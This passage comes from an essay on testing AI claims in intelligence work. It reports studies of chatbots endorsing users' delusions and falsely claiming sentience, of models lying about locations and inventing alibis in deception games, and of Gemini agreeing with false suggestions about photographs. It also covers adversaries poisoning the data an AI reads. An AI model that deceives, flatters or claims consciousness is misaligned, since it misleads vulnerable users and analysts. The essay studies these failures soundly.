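*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 users and had other models answer the users' messages in place of the original chatbot. The researchers had chosen the excerpts for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, so these appeared in 86% of the original replies. The rate was 50% when GPT-4o answered again, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not always better.

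The rate also rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages the researchers added. This seems to conflict with the finding that conversation history made the safest models more careful. But the models were different, and Lee's conversation followed a textbook pattern of escalation, which may be easier to recognize than a real person's.

Researchers can read the reasoning of Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models in *DelusionEval*. That reasoning often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role play. In one case, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive within the narrative. A user who takes the narrative for reality can't tell that the model is treating it as fiction.

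Most of these conversations were about conscious machines and new physics, so their percentages don't apply to claims about an adversary, but false claims about an adversary probably grow in the same way. A private person who has spent weeks telling a chatbot about a hostile neighbor should expect its description of the neighbor to reflect those conversations.

### A source that gains from alarm

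A company that sells threat detection may prefer its customers to be somewhat more worried than the facts justify. It may also expect more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from a source like this. In their model, the sender knows the truth and can send any message without penalty. The listener can't check the message but knows how the sender's interests differ from their own.

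Suppose the threat level t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener chooses a response r and wants it to match the threat, so the listener's loss is (r − t)². The sender wants the response to exceed the threat by a fixed bias b, so the sender's loss is (r − t − b)². If the bias is 0.1 and the threat is 0.5, the listener wants a response of 0.5, but the sender wants 0.6.

The listener can't rely on exact reports in this situation. If the listener believed every number, the sender would report 0.6 when the threat was 0.5. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the sender would add 0.2 instead.

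A cruder message can work. Suppose the sender reports only whether the threat is below or above some level x. A listener who hears "below" responds in the middle of that range, at x/2, and one who hears "above" responds at (1 + x)/2. When the threat is exactly x, the sender must have no preference between the two messages, because otherwise it would shift the boundary. The response it wants, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

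x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 1/4

x = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, x is 0.3, and the listener responds at 0.15 or 0.65. The sender now has no reason to lie. If the threat is 0.25, the sender wants a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports "below". If the threat is 0.35, the sender wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it reports "above".

With a bias of 0.25, x is zero, so the sender would report "above" at every threat level and the listener would learn nothing from its message. More generally, a message can distinguish n levels only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias.

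| Sender's bias towards alarm | Most levels a message can distinguish | Where the boundaries are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six boundaries, closer together at the low end |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

Even the message with two levels is useful, because it reduces the listener's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. But if a display shows such a sender's threat estimate as "0.62", the listener shouldn't believe that precision.

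Reassurance from an alarmist source is also more informative than its alarms. With a bias of 0.1, a report of "below" narrows the threat to a range 0.3 wide, while "above" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide.

These results are the best case for the listener under the model's assumptions. There is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores the sender, who then has no reason to send anything meaningful. A real listener may also not know how large the bias is, or whether there is one. But a listener who can check some claims later and drop a vendor that exaggerates can learn more than the model allows.

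Companion apps may have a different bias, because a company can profit from long conversations. In the logs of 19 users, conversations lasted at least 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. This doesn't show that any company wanted such messages. Chatbot companies often deny optimizing for the time people spend on their products, as Moore and colleagues note, and people who already believed the chatbot was conscious may have talked to it for longer.

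### Lying about who was where

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth, but it is usually hard to show that a real AI had the right information and stated something else. Social deduction games make this easier. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who do jobs around a spaceship, and a few are secretly impostors who kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players discuss where everyone was and vote on whom to throw out. The game's log records every move, so researchers can compare each alibi with the player's real location.

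The same model can also play both roles. Suppose it misstates its location in 3% of its alibis as a crewmate and 20% as an impostor. The 3% is a fair estimate of its honest error rate, and the additional 17 percentage points as an impostor probably come from its different goal in that role.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2, a fairly old model, played every role. They used another model, Gemini, to sort deceptive statements into types. About 91% of these were equivocation, such as a player saying it was near a certain room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, such as an impostor claiming to have been in the medical bay the whole time when it had been elsewhere. Players equivocated more in games with more ejections, but none of the types reliably helped impostors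 win.

The low share of falsehoods is less reassuring than it looks because the players rarely made claims that could be false. About 98% of all statements were proposals or instructions, such as a suggestion to check a room. The researchers also compared the types of deception by role, which suggests that innocent players' statements were labeled as deception too, so some of the equivocation may be ordinary vagueness from a weak model.

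The result gives listeners a reason to ask for a definite place and time. "It was near the port earlier" is hard to prove wrong, and a deceptive AI could choose such wording for that reason. But an honest system with poor data should also be vague, so vagueness alone is not a sign of deception.

GPT models did lie outright in an older game called Hoodwinked. According to *AI Deception* (2023), they often killed another player when the two were alone in a room, then made up an alibi or blamed someone else. GPT-4 usually did better at this than smaller models.

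*Lies We Can See* (2026) uses a stricter method to find deception in a version of Among Us with two impostors and five or six crewmates. The program that labels deceptive acts receives the complete game log and every player's true role. It may label only acts by impostors, must cite the game step and an exact quotation for each, and must leave out truthful behavior. An intelligence agency almost never has such a complete record of what its own AI had access to and what the adversary really did.

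A second AI is not a dependable judge of whether the first one is lying. In the Werewolf test described earlier, models judged other players' honesty with accuracy close to chance. However, Werewolf, in which villagers try to find the killers among them, involves more lies about who a player is than about where they were. Milkowski and Weninger also cite research in which models that reason at length were better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

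All these games reward impostors for deceiving other players. The results show that models can lie about a location when they have a reason to, but they don't show how often an AI lies to the analyst it works for.

### What an adversary can feed the AI

An adversary can mislead the AI without any access to it, by changing what the sensors detect or what the documents contain. Even an accurate system will then report the false picture.

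Decoys fool software when it tries to recognize an object. In the 18th Airborne Corps exercise described earlier, the algorithm found an inflatable tank, which counted as a success because the inflatable was the target. In a war, the same detection would be a mistake. A good decoy has the shape of a tank, so better recognition of tank shapes doesn't solve this. A heat sensor might reveal the decoy if it has no warm engine.

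Faking a position signal is simpler still. Many ships broadcast their identity and location, and a crew can switch the transmitter off or send a false position. A data-fusion platform that accepts the false broadcast will show the ship wherever the crew chooses. Radar and satellite pictures are a good check because they don't depend on what the crew transmits.

An adversary can plant documents to mislead others about its intentions. In 1943, British intelligence put a body in the sea off Spain with papers suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia, when they were about to invade Sicily. A language model could have translated and summarized those papers perfectly, but its user would still have needed to ask how the papers got there and who might have wanted the Germans to read them.

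An adversary can also corrupt the data that an AI learns from or looks up. Secret databases are hard to reach, but a chatbot with a search tool reads web pages that anyone can publish. If ten websites carry the same false report of troop movements, the chatbot may present them as ten independent sources.

Evidence from several independent sources can agree because the adversary arranged all of it. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to suggest an attack near Calais. A German analyst could have compared a photograph, an intercept and a spy's report, found that they matched, and become more confident in a false conclusion.

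Even a small chance of deception matters. In the earlier example of two alarms about a ship, the probability of weapons was 77% if the alarms' errors were independent. Suppose an adversary also stages evidence that sets off both alarms for 1% of ships without weapons. The probability then falls to about 40%. The listener should estimate the chance of deception before the alarms go off, because afterwards they could dismiss any unwelcome evidence as deception.

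### How models handle conflicting reports

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's decisions change when some of its information is wrong. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and had nine models act as the commander. Three language models scored each plan from 0 to 1, using a checklist that covered the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the protection of the commander's own troops.

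The researchers then removed some of the information or replaced it with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in every condition described here.

| Information given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Decision score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with conflicting reports | 0.48 |

A model that recognized and ignored every false report would have been in roughly the same position as one with 40% of its information missing. That loss of information accounts for about 0.10 of the fall. The other 0.26 is roughly the effect of false reports the model couldn't identify, although the missing-information and conflicting-information conditions don't match exactly because the researchers removed whole sentences in the first and replaced individual data points in the second.

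The models often picked one version of events and ignored the contradiction. This is dangerous for someone who sees only the final recommendation, because they won't know that half the reports placed the enemy somewhere else. They can ask for the conflicting reports separately before asking for a conclusion.

*WARBENCH* scores a model's plans but not its beliefs about where the enemy is, so a model could have located a unit correctly and still attacked it badly. The published results include no human commanders working from the same reports, who might also have done badly. The contradictions between reports were spread at random through each scenario. A real adversary would put a few false reports where they did the most damage and try to make them consistent with each other, which might leave the model no contradiction to notice.

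### Why a good record may not last

Most accuracy tests use an adversary who doesn't know about the system or hasn't had time to respond to it. Suppose a classifier examines 100 sites, 10 of which hold missile launchers. It flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the empty sites. On average, 9 of its 13.5 flags are right, a precision of 67%.

The adversary then loses some launchers, replaces them and works out how the other side found them. It puts decoys on 30 of the empty sites, and the classifier mistakes 24 of them (80%) for launchers. The classifier also wrongly flags 3 of the sites that are still empty, so only 9 of its 36 flags are right, or 25%. If the crews also hide their launchers so well that the classifier finds only half of them, precision falls to 16%, even though nobody has touched the software and the original test was fair.

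An adversary can also fake signs of its intentions. In the earlier example, moving blood supplies towards a border was good evidence of an attack because armies that were bluffing rarely did it. Once an adversary learns that an AI watches for this, it can move blood supplies during a bluff. If it does so in 80% of bluffs as well as 80% of attacks, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 1, and the movement no longer helps to distinguish an attack from a bluff.

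Some signs stay reliable longer than others because they are harder to fake. A false radio signal is easy to send, but an army that wants to fake a whole division's fuel consumption has to burn the fuel or deceive everyone who measures it. An AI's accuracy will probably fall fastest where its evidence is easiest to fake.

An adversary can also learn about an AI system from how a force uses it. During the Second World War, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had located from decoded messages, so that the convoy's crew would think the aircraft had found them. If a force attacks every target within minutes of its AI naming it, with no other visible source for the target's location, the adversary has a chance to work out what the AI can detect.

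Staff can check whether the adversary has adapted by scoring recent claims separately from older ones. If a system has been right 90% of the time and four of its next ten claims are wrong, something has probably changed, because a system that was still 90% accurate would do that badly only about 1% of the time. But the score will stay high if staff count each destroyed decoy as a destroyed launcher, so somebody has to examine at least some of the wreckage.

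## How can a claim be tested directly?

Sending a patrol into the third valley would show whether the launcher there is real, but it could also get soldiers killed. The listener usually has safer and easier options. The easiest is to read what the AI read, which may take only a few minutes and puts nobody at risk.

### Opening the sources

An AI's claim often contains several statements, each of which needs its own support. Suppose a chatbot writes that a freighter left Shanghai on 3 May with centrifuge parts for a secret nuclear program, and cites three documents. An analyst can split the sentence into its separate statements and open each document to see which of them it supports.

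| Statement | Cited item | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| The freighter left Shanghai on 3 May | A port log | An entry for the ship's departure on that date |
| It is carrying centrifuge parts | The ship's manifest | "Machined aluminum tubes", which have many uses |
| The parts are for a secret nuclear program | An intercepted phone call | A conversation from 2023 about another ship |

Only the first statement has good support. If tracing the sources shows that the AI had no good grounds for a claim, the claim's probability should go back to roughly what it was before anyone asked the AI. The ship may still be carrying centrifuge parts, because tracing the sources can't show that a claim is false.

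The analyst has to check whether each item exists, how old it is, and whether it supports the exact claim or only a similar one. The last check needs the most care, since an entry about metal tubes can look like proof to someone already thinking about centrifuges.

There is little evidence on how often AI citations pass such checks in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, most of them about using AI on public information. More than twenty named fabrication as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system of this kind fabricates. That system connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to a purpose-built collection of documents. Its citations were accurate 96% of the time and its facts 92% of the time. Its fabrication rate was 4%, and it failed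 to complete 11% of its tasks.

Newer models may do better, but the test was also easy, because the documents were a curated private collection and nobody was trying to mislead the system. Even if 96% of citations are good, a report with 20 citations has only a 44% chance of containing no bad ones, assuming errors are independent. The analyst should therefore open every item that supports the main claim, not just a sample.

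A report can also mislead when all its citations are accurate. Palmieri and colleagues point out that accurate citations don't guarantee that a system selected and weighed its evidence well. Suppose the files hold ten independent documents about a ship. Three are each twice as likely to exist if the ship is carrying weapons, and the other seven are each twice as likely to exist if it isn't. Together they divide the odds of weapons by 16. If a chatbot cites only the first three, the evidence appears to multiply the odds by 8, and checking the citations wouldn't reveal the omission. The analyst could look for missing evidence by asking, in a new conversation, what in the files suggests an ordinary cargo, or by searching the files without the AI.

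The cited document may itself be false. The survey describes an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks, read real threat reports and fakes written by GPT-2, a model from 2019. They judged the fakes to be true about as often as the real ones. Ten people is a small sample, but GPT-2 was very weak by current standards. The analyst has to check where the document came from, as with the papers the British planted off Spain in 1943.

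Pictures need the same checks. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, staff of the human rights organization WITNESS describe giving Gemini a picture of a shopping center in Kut, Iraq, with a false timestamp of 15 October 2025. Gemini found that the shadows and street activity fitted the time of day. But the building had burned down that July, and the staff had used an image generator to restore it in the picture. Gemini mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now.

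Asking a chatbot to confirm a picture is also a poor check because the chatbot may agree with a false suggestion in the question. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked a neutral question. When WITNESS staff said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini agreed and added supporting details.

Even a correct location doesn't show that a picture is genuine. In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Investigators worked out the coordinates by matching the buildings, and nobody disputes that the strike happened. But experts who examined the video with AI-detection tools found signs that somebody had altered it. Matching buildings can disprove a claim about where a video was filmed, but it can't confirm everything in the video.

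A private person can open a chatbot's links in the same way. Adam Hourican could have asked Ani for the meeting log it said it had read, but to check it he would have needed a copy from outside the chat.

### A different kind of sensor

If the documents support the claim, the listener can check the target with a sensor that is prone to different errors. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, relied on this method during the Cold War. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars then tracked the missile. Another heat source might cause a false satellite detection, but it wouldn't normally appear on radar as an approaching missile.

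On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers noticed the contradictions within about a minute, Brown wrote, and dismissed the warning in less than six.

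The missiles came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and had somehow got into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, took off before the alarm was over. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

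Officers could check whether the attack on their display was real because some of the sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. A second screen fed by the same computers would have shown the same attack, so a commander who doubts an AI's map should look directly at the radar or video.

The sensors also had to be working for a lack of detections to be evidence against an attack. If satellites would detect an attack by 200 missiles 99% of the time, their failure to detect anything divides the odds of such an attack by about 100.

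Brown's account may be too reassuring. He was defending a system his own department ran. He told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any US nuclear forces, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Another publication by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the warning appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

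Luck also helped. Officers were skeptical from the start because tensions with the Soviet Union were low at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have launched bombers if the false alarm had come during a crisis or at the same moment as Soviet missile tests.

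The next serious false alarm came early on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

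NORAD constantly sent test messages to the command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD then gave the test messages a different format. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

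A warning system's stated confidence was little help in these years in judging whether its warning was true. The White House aide Odom (1979) told his superior in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that in October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

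More sensors could not have revealed the purpose of a launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union set off an alarm by launching four real missiles from the Kuril Islands, but the crews were only training.

### Five missiles over Montana

Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system gave the alert its highest level of reliability. He told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, and no missiles arrived.

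Other operators told him that they had detected no missiles. This may not have been strong evidence. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites. If the operators were watching those radars, they would have seen nothing in the first minutes even during a real attack.

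Petrov relied more on a judgment about American intentions. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He was also suspicious because the alert was so strong. He doubted that a target could have passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks in those circumstances.

This was good reasoning, but a small first strike on Soviet command posts could have looked much the same. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50 and admitted he had never been sure. He thought another officer on duty that night would have passed the alarm up the chain of command. It is less clear that a war would have followed, because Soviet leaders might well have waited for more evidence before launching anything.

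Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. Any identical satellite in the same position would have made the same error. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite over the Atlantic that could view the American missile fields from a very different angle. A second sensor of the same type can therefore be a useful check if whatever caused the first sensor's error is unlikely to affect it too.

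A second sensor could be an infrared camera or a person with binoculars, but not another AI looking at the same photograph. Someone whose chatbot warns that a person is outside their home can check a doorbell camera from behind a locked door.

### Making the adversary react

When a claim can't be checked with sensors, the person who hears it may be able to get the adversary to reveal the answer. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers knew from Japanese messages that a large force was going to attack a place called "AF". Joseph Rochefort, who led the codebreakers in Hawaii, was confident that AF was Midway, a pair of small islands about 1,200 miles northwest of Pearl Harbor. Pruitt recounts that in March a Japanese plane reporting on the weather near Midway had mentioned AF.

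Others thought AF might be Samoa, Hawaii or the US West Coast, according to *Water Shortage* (2021), an account by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had too few ships to defend every possible target. Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* describes how Jasper Holmes, an analyst in Rochefort's unit, devised a test. Holmes knew how Midway got its fresh water, and he proposed that the garrison report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. The order went by undersea cable so the Japanese couldn't intercept it.

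On 22 May the US Navy's codebreakers in Melbourne circulated a translated Japanese message reporting that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks.

To see how strong this evidence was, suppose Nimitz had thought there was a 70% chance that AF was Midway, or odds of 70 to 30. If AF was Midway, there was perhaps a 50% chance that the Japanese would pick up the complaint and repeat it in a message the Americans could read. If AF was somewhere else, there was perhaps a 1% chance of a message about a water shortage at AF in the same few days. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become 3,500 to 30, and the probability rises to about 99%.

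Silence would have been much weaker evidence, lowering the probability only from 70% to about 54%, because the Japanese might have missed the broadcast or the Americans might have missed the reply. The test could also have refuted Rochefort's theory if the Japanese had reported a water shortage at Midway under a different pair of letters.

The Japanese might have recognized the trick and used "AF" to mislead the Americans. If there was a 2% chance of their doing this when AF was somewhere else, the likelihood ratio falls to about 17 and the probability to 97.5%. Nimitz would still have had strong grounds to act. But the test concerned only the meaning of "AF". The evidence that an attack was coming, and when, came from other messages.

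The evidence for the story is uneven. Parker searched the Pacific command's message files and war diary, found no record of the order to Midway, and originally wrote that no direct evidence of the episode existed. Donald Showers, who had been a young officer at the desk next to Holmes's, then sent him an eyewitness account. Showers and Holmes disagree about whose desk the conversation took place at, which is unsurprising after so many years. But the text of the report from Melbourne survives and is good evidence that the Japanese repeated the complaint.

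The Melbourne codebreakers added a note to that report saying they had asked for a check on whether the water message was authentic, so they probably didn't know about the trick. This makes their translation more trustworthy, because people hoping to find a water shortage might have read one into a partly decoded message.

Anyone who tests an AI's claim by planting false information should hide the test from the AI as well as from the adversary. Suppose an AI says that an enemy unit is listening to a certain radio channel. The staff falsely announce on that channel that a convoy will cross a certain bridge at noon, and they watch for drones there. If the AI can read the announcement, it may predict drones at the bridge just because it read it. The staff should put the false announcement only where the adversary could find it, and look for the drones with their own cameras.

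A false complaint about water was unlikely to make the Japanese do anything dangerous. Other provocations are riskier, such as sending an aircraft towards a border to see whether the enemy turns on its radars. A private person who fears someone should not try to provoke them at all.

### Predictions written in advance

The listener can also wait and see what happens, which takes time but may need no special equipment. This works much better if the listener first writes down what should happen if the claim is true, and by when. Hart and Goldwater set out a sequence of expected events for a Soviet attack from both submarines and land.

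| What should happen in a real attack | When |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launches | Shortly after launch |
| Coastal radars detect missiles from submarines | Within minutes |
| Northern radars detect land-based missiles | Several minutes after that |
| Another radar tracks the land-based missiles | Near the end of a flight of about 30 minutes |

The officers in June 1980 knew this sequence, which helped them see that the changing numbers on their displays made no sense. The sequence also shows when a missing detection becomes evidence that a warning is false. The northern radars are not expected to detect anything one minute after a launch from Siberia, but if they are working and still detect nothing after 20 minutes, the warning is almost certainly false.

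Intelligence agencies keep similar lists of warning signs for slower events, such as an army preparing to invade. A list is much less useful if it covers only one explanation. The KGB's lists for Operation RYAN included lit windows in British government buildings, but its officers also needed to know how often officials worked late when nobody was planning a war.

Suppose an AI claims that a freighter with its transponder off is taking weapons to an enemy port. The freighter might instead be smuggling fuel, or its transponder might be broken. For each explanation, the staff write down how likely certain events are to happen by set deadlines.

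| Event | Deadline | If it carries weapons | If it smuggles fuel | If the transponder is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew reports a fault by radio | Tuesday noon | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| It meets a tanker at sea | Wednesday midnight | 5% | 70% | 5% |
| It docks at the naval pier | Friday midnight | 70% | 5% | 5% |

Before the first deadline, the staff think there is a 5% chance of weapons, a 35% chance of fuel and a 60% chance of a broken transponder. The crew reports no fault, the ship meets no tanker, and on Friday it docks at the naval pier. For each explanation, the staff multiply its probability by how likely that explanation made the outcome at each deadline. For weapons this is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.030. For fuel it is about 0.005, and for a broken transponder about 0.006. The chance of weapons is now 0.030 out of a total of about 0.040, or 74%.

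This calculation assumes that the events are independent once the explanation is known, and that the staff have thought of every plausible explanation. A freighter delivering food to the navy would also dock at the naval pier. If the staff add that explanation later, they have to estimate how well it predicts all three events, including the ones that don't fit.

If the ship docks at a commercial pier on Friday, the staff should record the prediction as wrong. Anyone who thinks the ship will move to the naval pier next week should state a new probability and deadline.

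Waiting is sensible only if it would not lead to disaster if the claim is true. A commander who hears that missiles will land in ten minutes can move people to shelters while officers check.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA for decades, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method for comparing several explanations at once. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) made it widely known. Heuer was concerned that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations equally well.

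An analyst who uses ACH lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, including things that should have happened but didn't. The analyst then marks, row by row, whether each item is consistent with each explanation. In the freighter example, the silent transponder fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however suspicious it looks. The naval pier fits the weapons explanation but not the other two.

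The analyst tries to reject explanations and tentatively favors the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The analyst then asks how the conclusion would change if an important piece of evidence were false or planted. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and lists future events that would change the assessment. These are advance predictions like those in the freighter table.

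The basic method has some weaknesses. If an analyst only counts the marks against each explanation, two weak items outweigh one strong one. Three reports from the same intercept may count three times. The table also leaves out base rates, so a very rare explanation can score as well as a common one.

Experiments provide only limited support for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) asked people to judge what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa as they received more evidence. ACH reduced the tendency to favor an early belief, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis, even though the method was designed for professionals.

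David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested working intelligence analysts on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using statistics about the tribes' characteristics. Some had just trained in ACH and used it, while the others used whatever method they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a 2019 study, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent.

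These were short exercises with small groups, and the tribes problem came with every possible answer listed. ACH might help more in real cases, where the main danger is that nobody has thought of the right explanation. But I don't think a completed table is a good reason to trust the conclusion. The table is more useful for finding missed explanations and choosing what to look for next. A chatbot can help with both, but a person should decide what the evidence shows about the chatbot's own claim.

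Mandel and colleagues found a simpler way to improve the probabilities. They adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, then combined the answers of several analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. A staff can do a rough version of this with the freighter. If an officer gives 60% for weapons, 40% for fuel and 30% for a broken transponder, the total is 130%, so the staff can divide each figure by 1.3 to get about 46%, 31% and 23%. They can then average these with the adjusted figures from other officers who made their estimates separately.

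## What can be tested when the facts stay out of reach?

Sometimes the listener can't check the facts because the documents are too secret to open, bad weather keeps the drones away, or the commander has to decide too soon. The listener can still question the AI more closely, compare it with other AIs, or look for signs that it is lying. A claim that fails one of these tests deserves less trust, but a false claim can pass all of them.

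Suppose an AI says that an enemy tank battalion is in the third valley. Its only evidence is a photograph from Monday morning, and the battalion left for the fourth valley that night. Because the AI is neither guessing nor lying, its mistake is hard to find without a newer photograph.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Either a claim or its denial must be true, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Two things together can't be more likely than either alone. A staff can check the AI's answers against these rules without knowing where the battalion is. It asks each question in a separate conversation so that the AI can't adjust one answer to fit another.

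| Question | The AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the battalion in the third valley? | 70% |
| Is the battalion anywhere else? | 45% |
| Will the battalion attack by Friday? | 40% |
| Is it in the third valley, and will it attack by Friday? | 50% |

The AI's answers for the third valley and for anywhere else add up to 115% instead of 100%. It also rates an attack by a battalion in the third valley as more likely than an attack by the same battalion from any position, including that valley. At least one answer in each pair is wrong, but the test can't show which.

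The staff can also ask for the parts of a forecast, combine them, and compare the result with the AI's direct answer. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that the battalion is in the third valley, a 50% chance that it attacks if it is there, and a 10% chance that it attacks if it is elsewhere. The overall chance of an attack should be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. If the AI says 60% when asked directly, its answers contradict each other.

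Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed tests like these for systems whose answers people can't grade. They began with Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change who is winning, but in rare cases it changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. They then asked GPT-4 about future events. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 points. It broke Bayes' rule equally badly in 58.8% of tests.

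Instructing GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question cut its failures on denials to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model can therefore improve on one test without becoming more consistent in general.

The simplest test, which compares the probabilities a forecaster gives to an event and to its denial, may also be the least informative about accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared ten tests on forecasters that used that year's models. Forecasters that contradicted themselves about conditional probabilities also tended to be inaccurate, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The correlations for the event-and-denial test were 0.60 and −0.36.

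Newer models mostly pass the simple tests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven models on short sets of records from which they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful or careless. This is close to what an intelligence analyst does. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own partial estimates, as in the 38% example. The two differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but other models had larger gaps.

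These gaps were useful warnings because, for every model, questions with a larger gap tended to have a less accurate direct answer. This is partly automatic, since if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Rewording the questions helped to explain the gaps. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps remained.

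The staff should also keep the background information the same in every conversation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models about future stock returns and found that irrelevant details in a question could make the models' contradictions ten times larger. A news headline about the company also increased them considerably. The paper measured contradictions by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the answers. At the AI's prices for the battalion, a bookmaker could sell a bet that pays $1 if it is in the third valley for 70 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it is anywhere else for 45 cents. Exactly one bet must win, so the bookmaker takes in $1.15, pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents.

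Consistent answers can still be wrong. An AI that answers 50% to every question passes the test of denials, and one that is certain of a single false story passes every consistency test. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing contradictory forecasts from GPT-5.1. A language model with no special training for the task removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score about 4% worse. The paper's own method, a model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before changing them, reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by about 9%.

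When an AI seems to contradict itself, the staff should read its reasons for both answers before trying to correct the numbers. With the tank battalion, they might find no contradiction, because an AI that relies on Monday's photograph could consistently give 90% for the third valley and 10% for anywhere else.

### Asking again and changing the question

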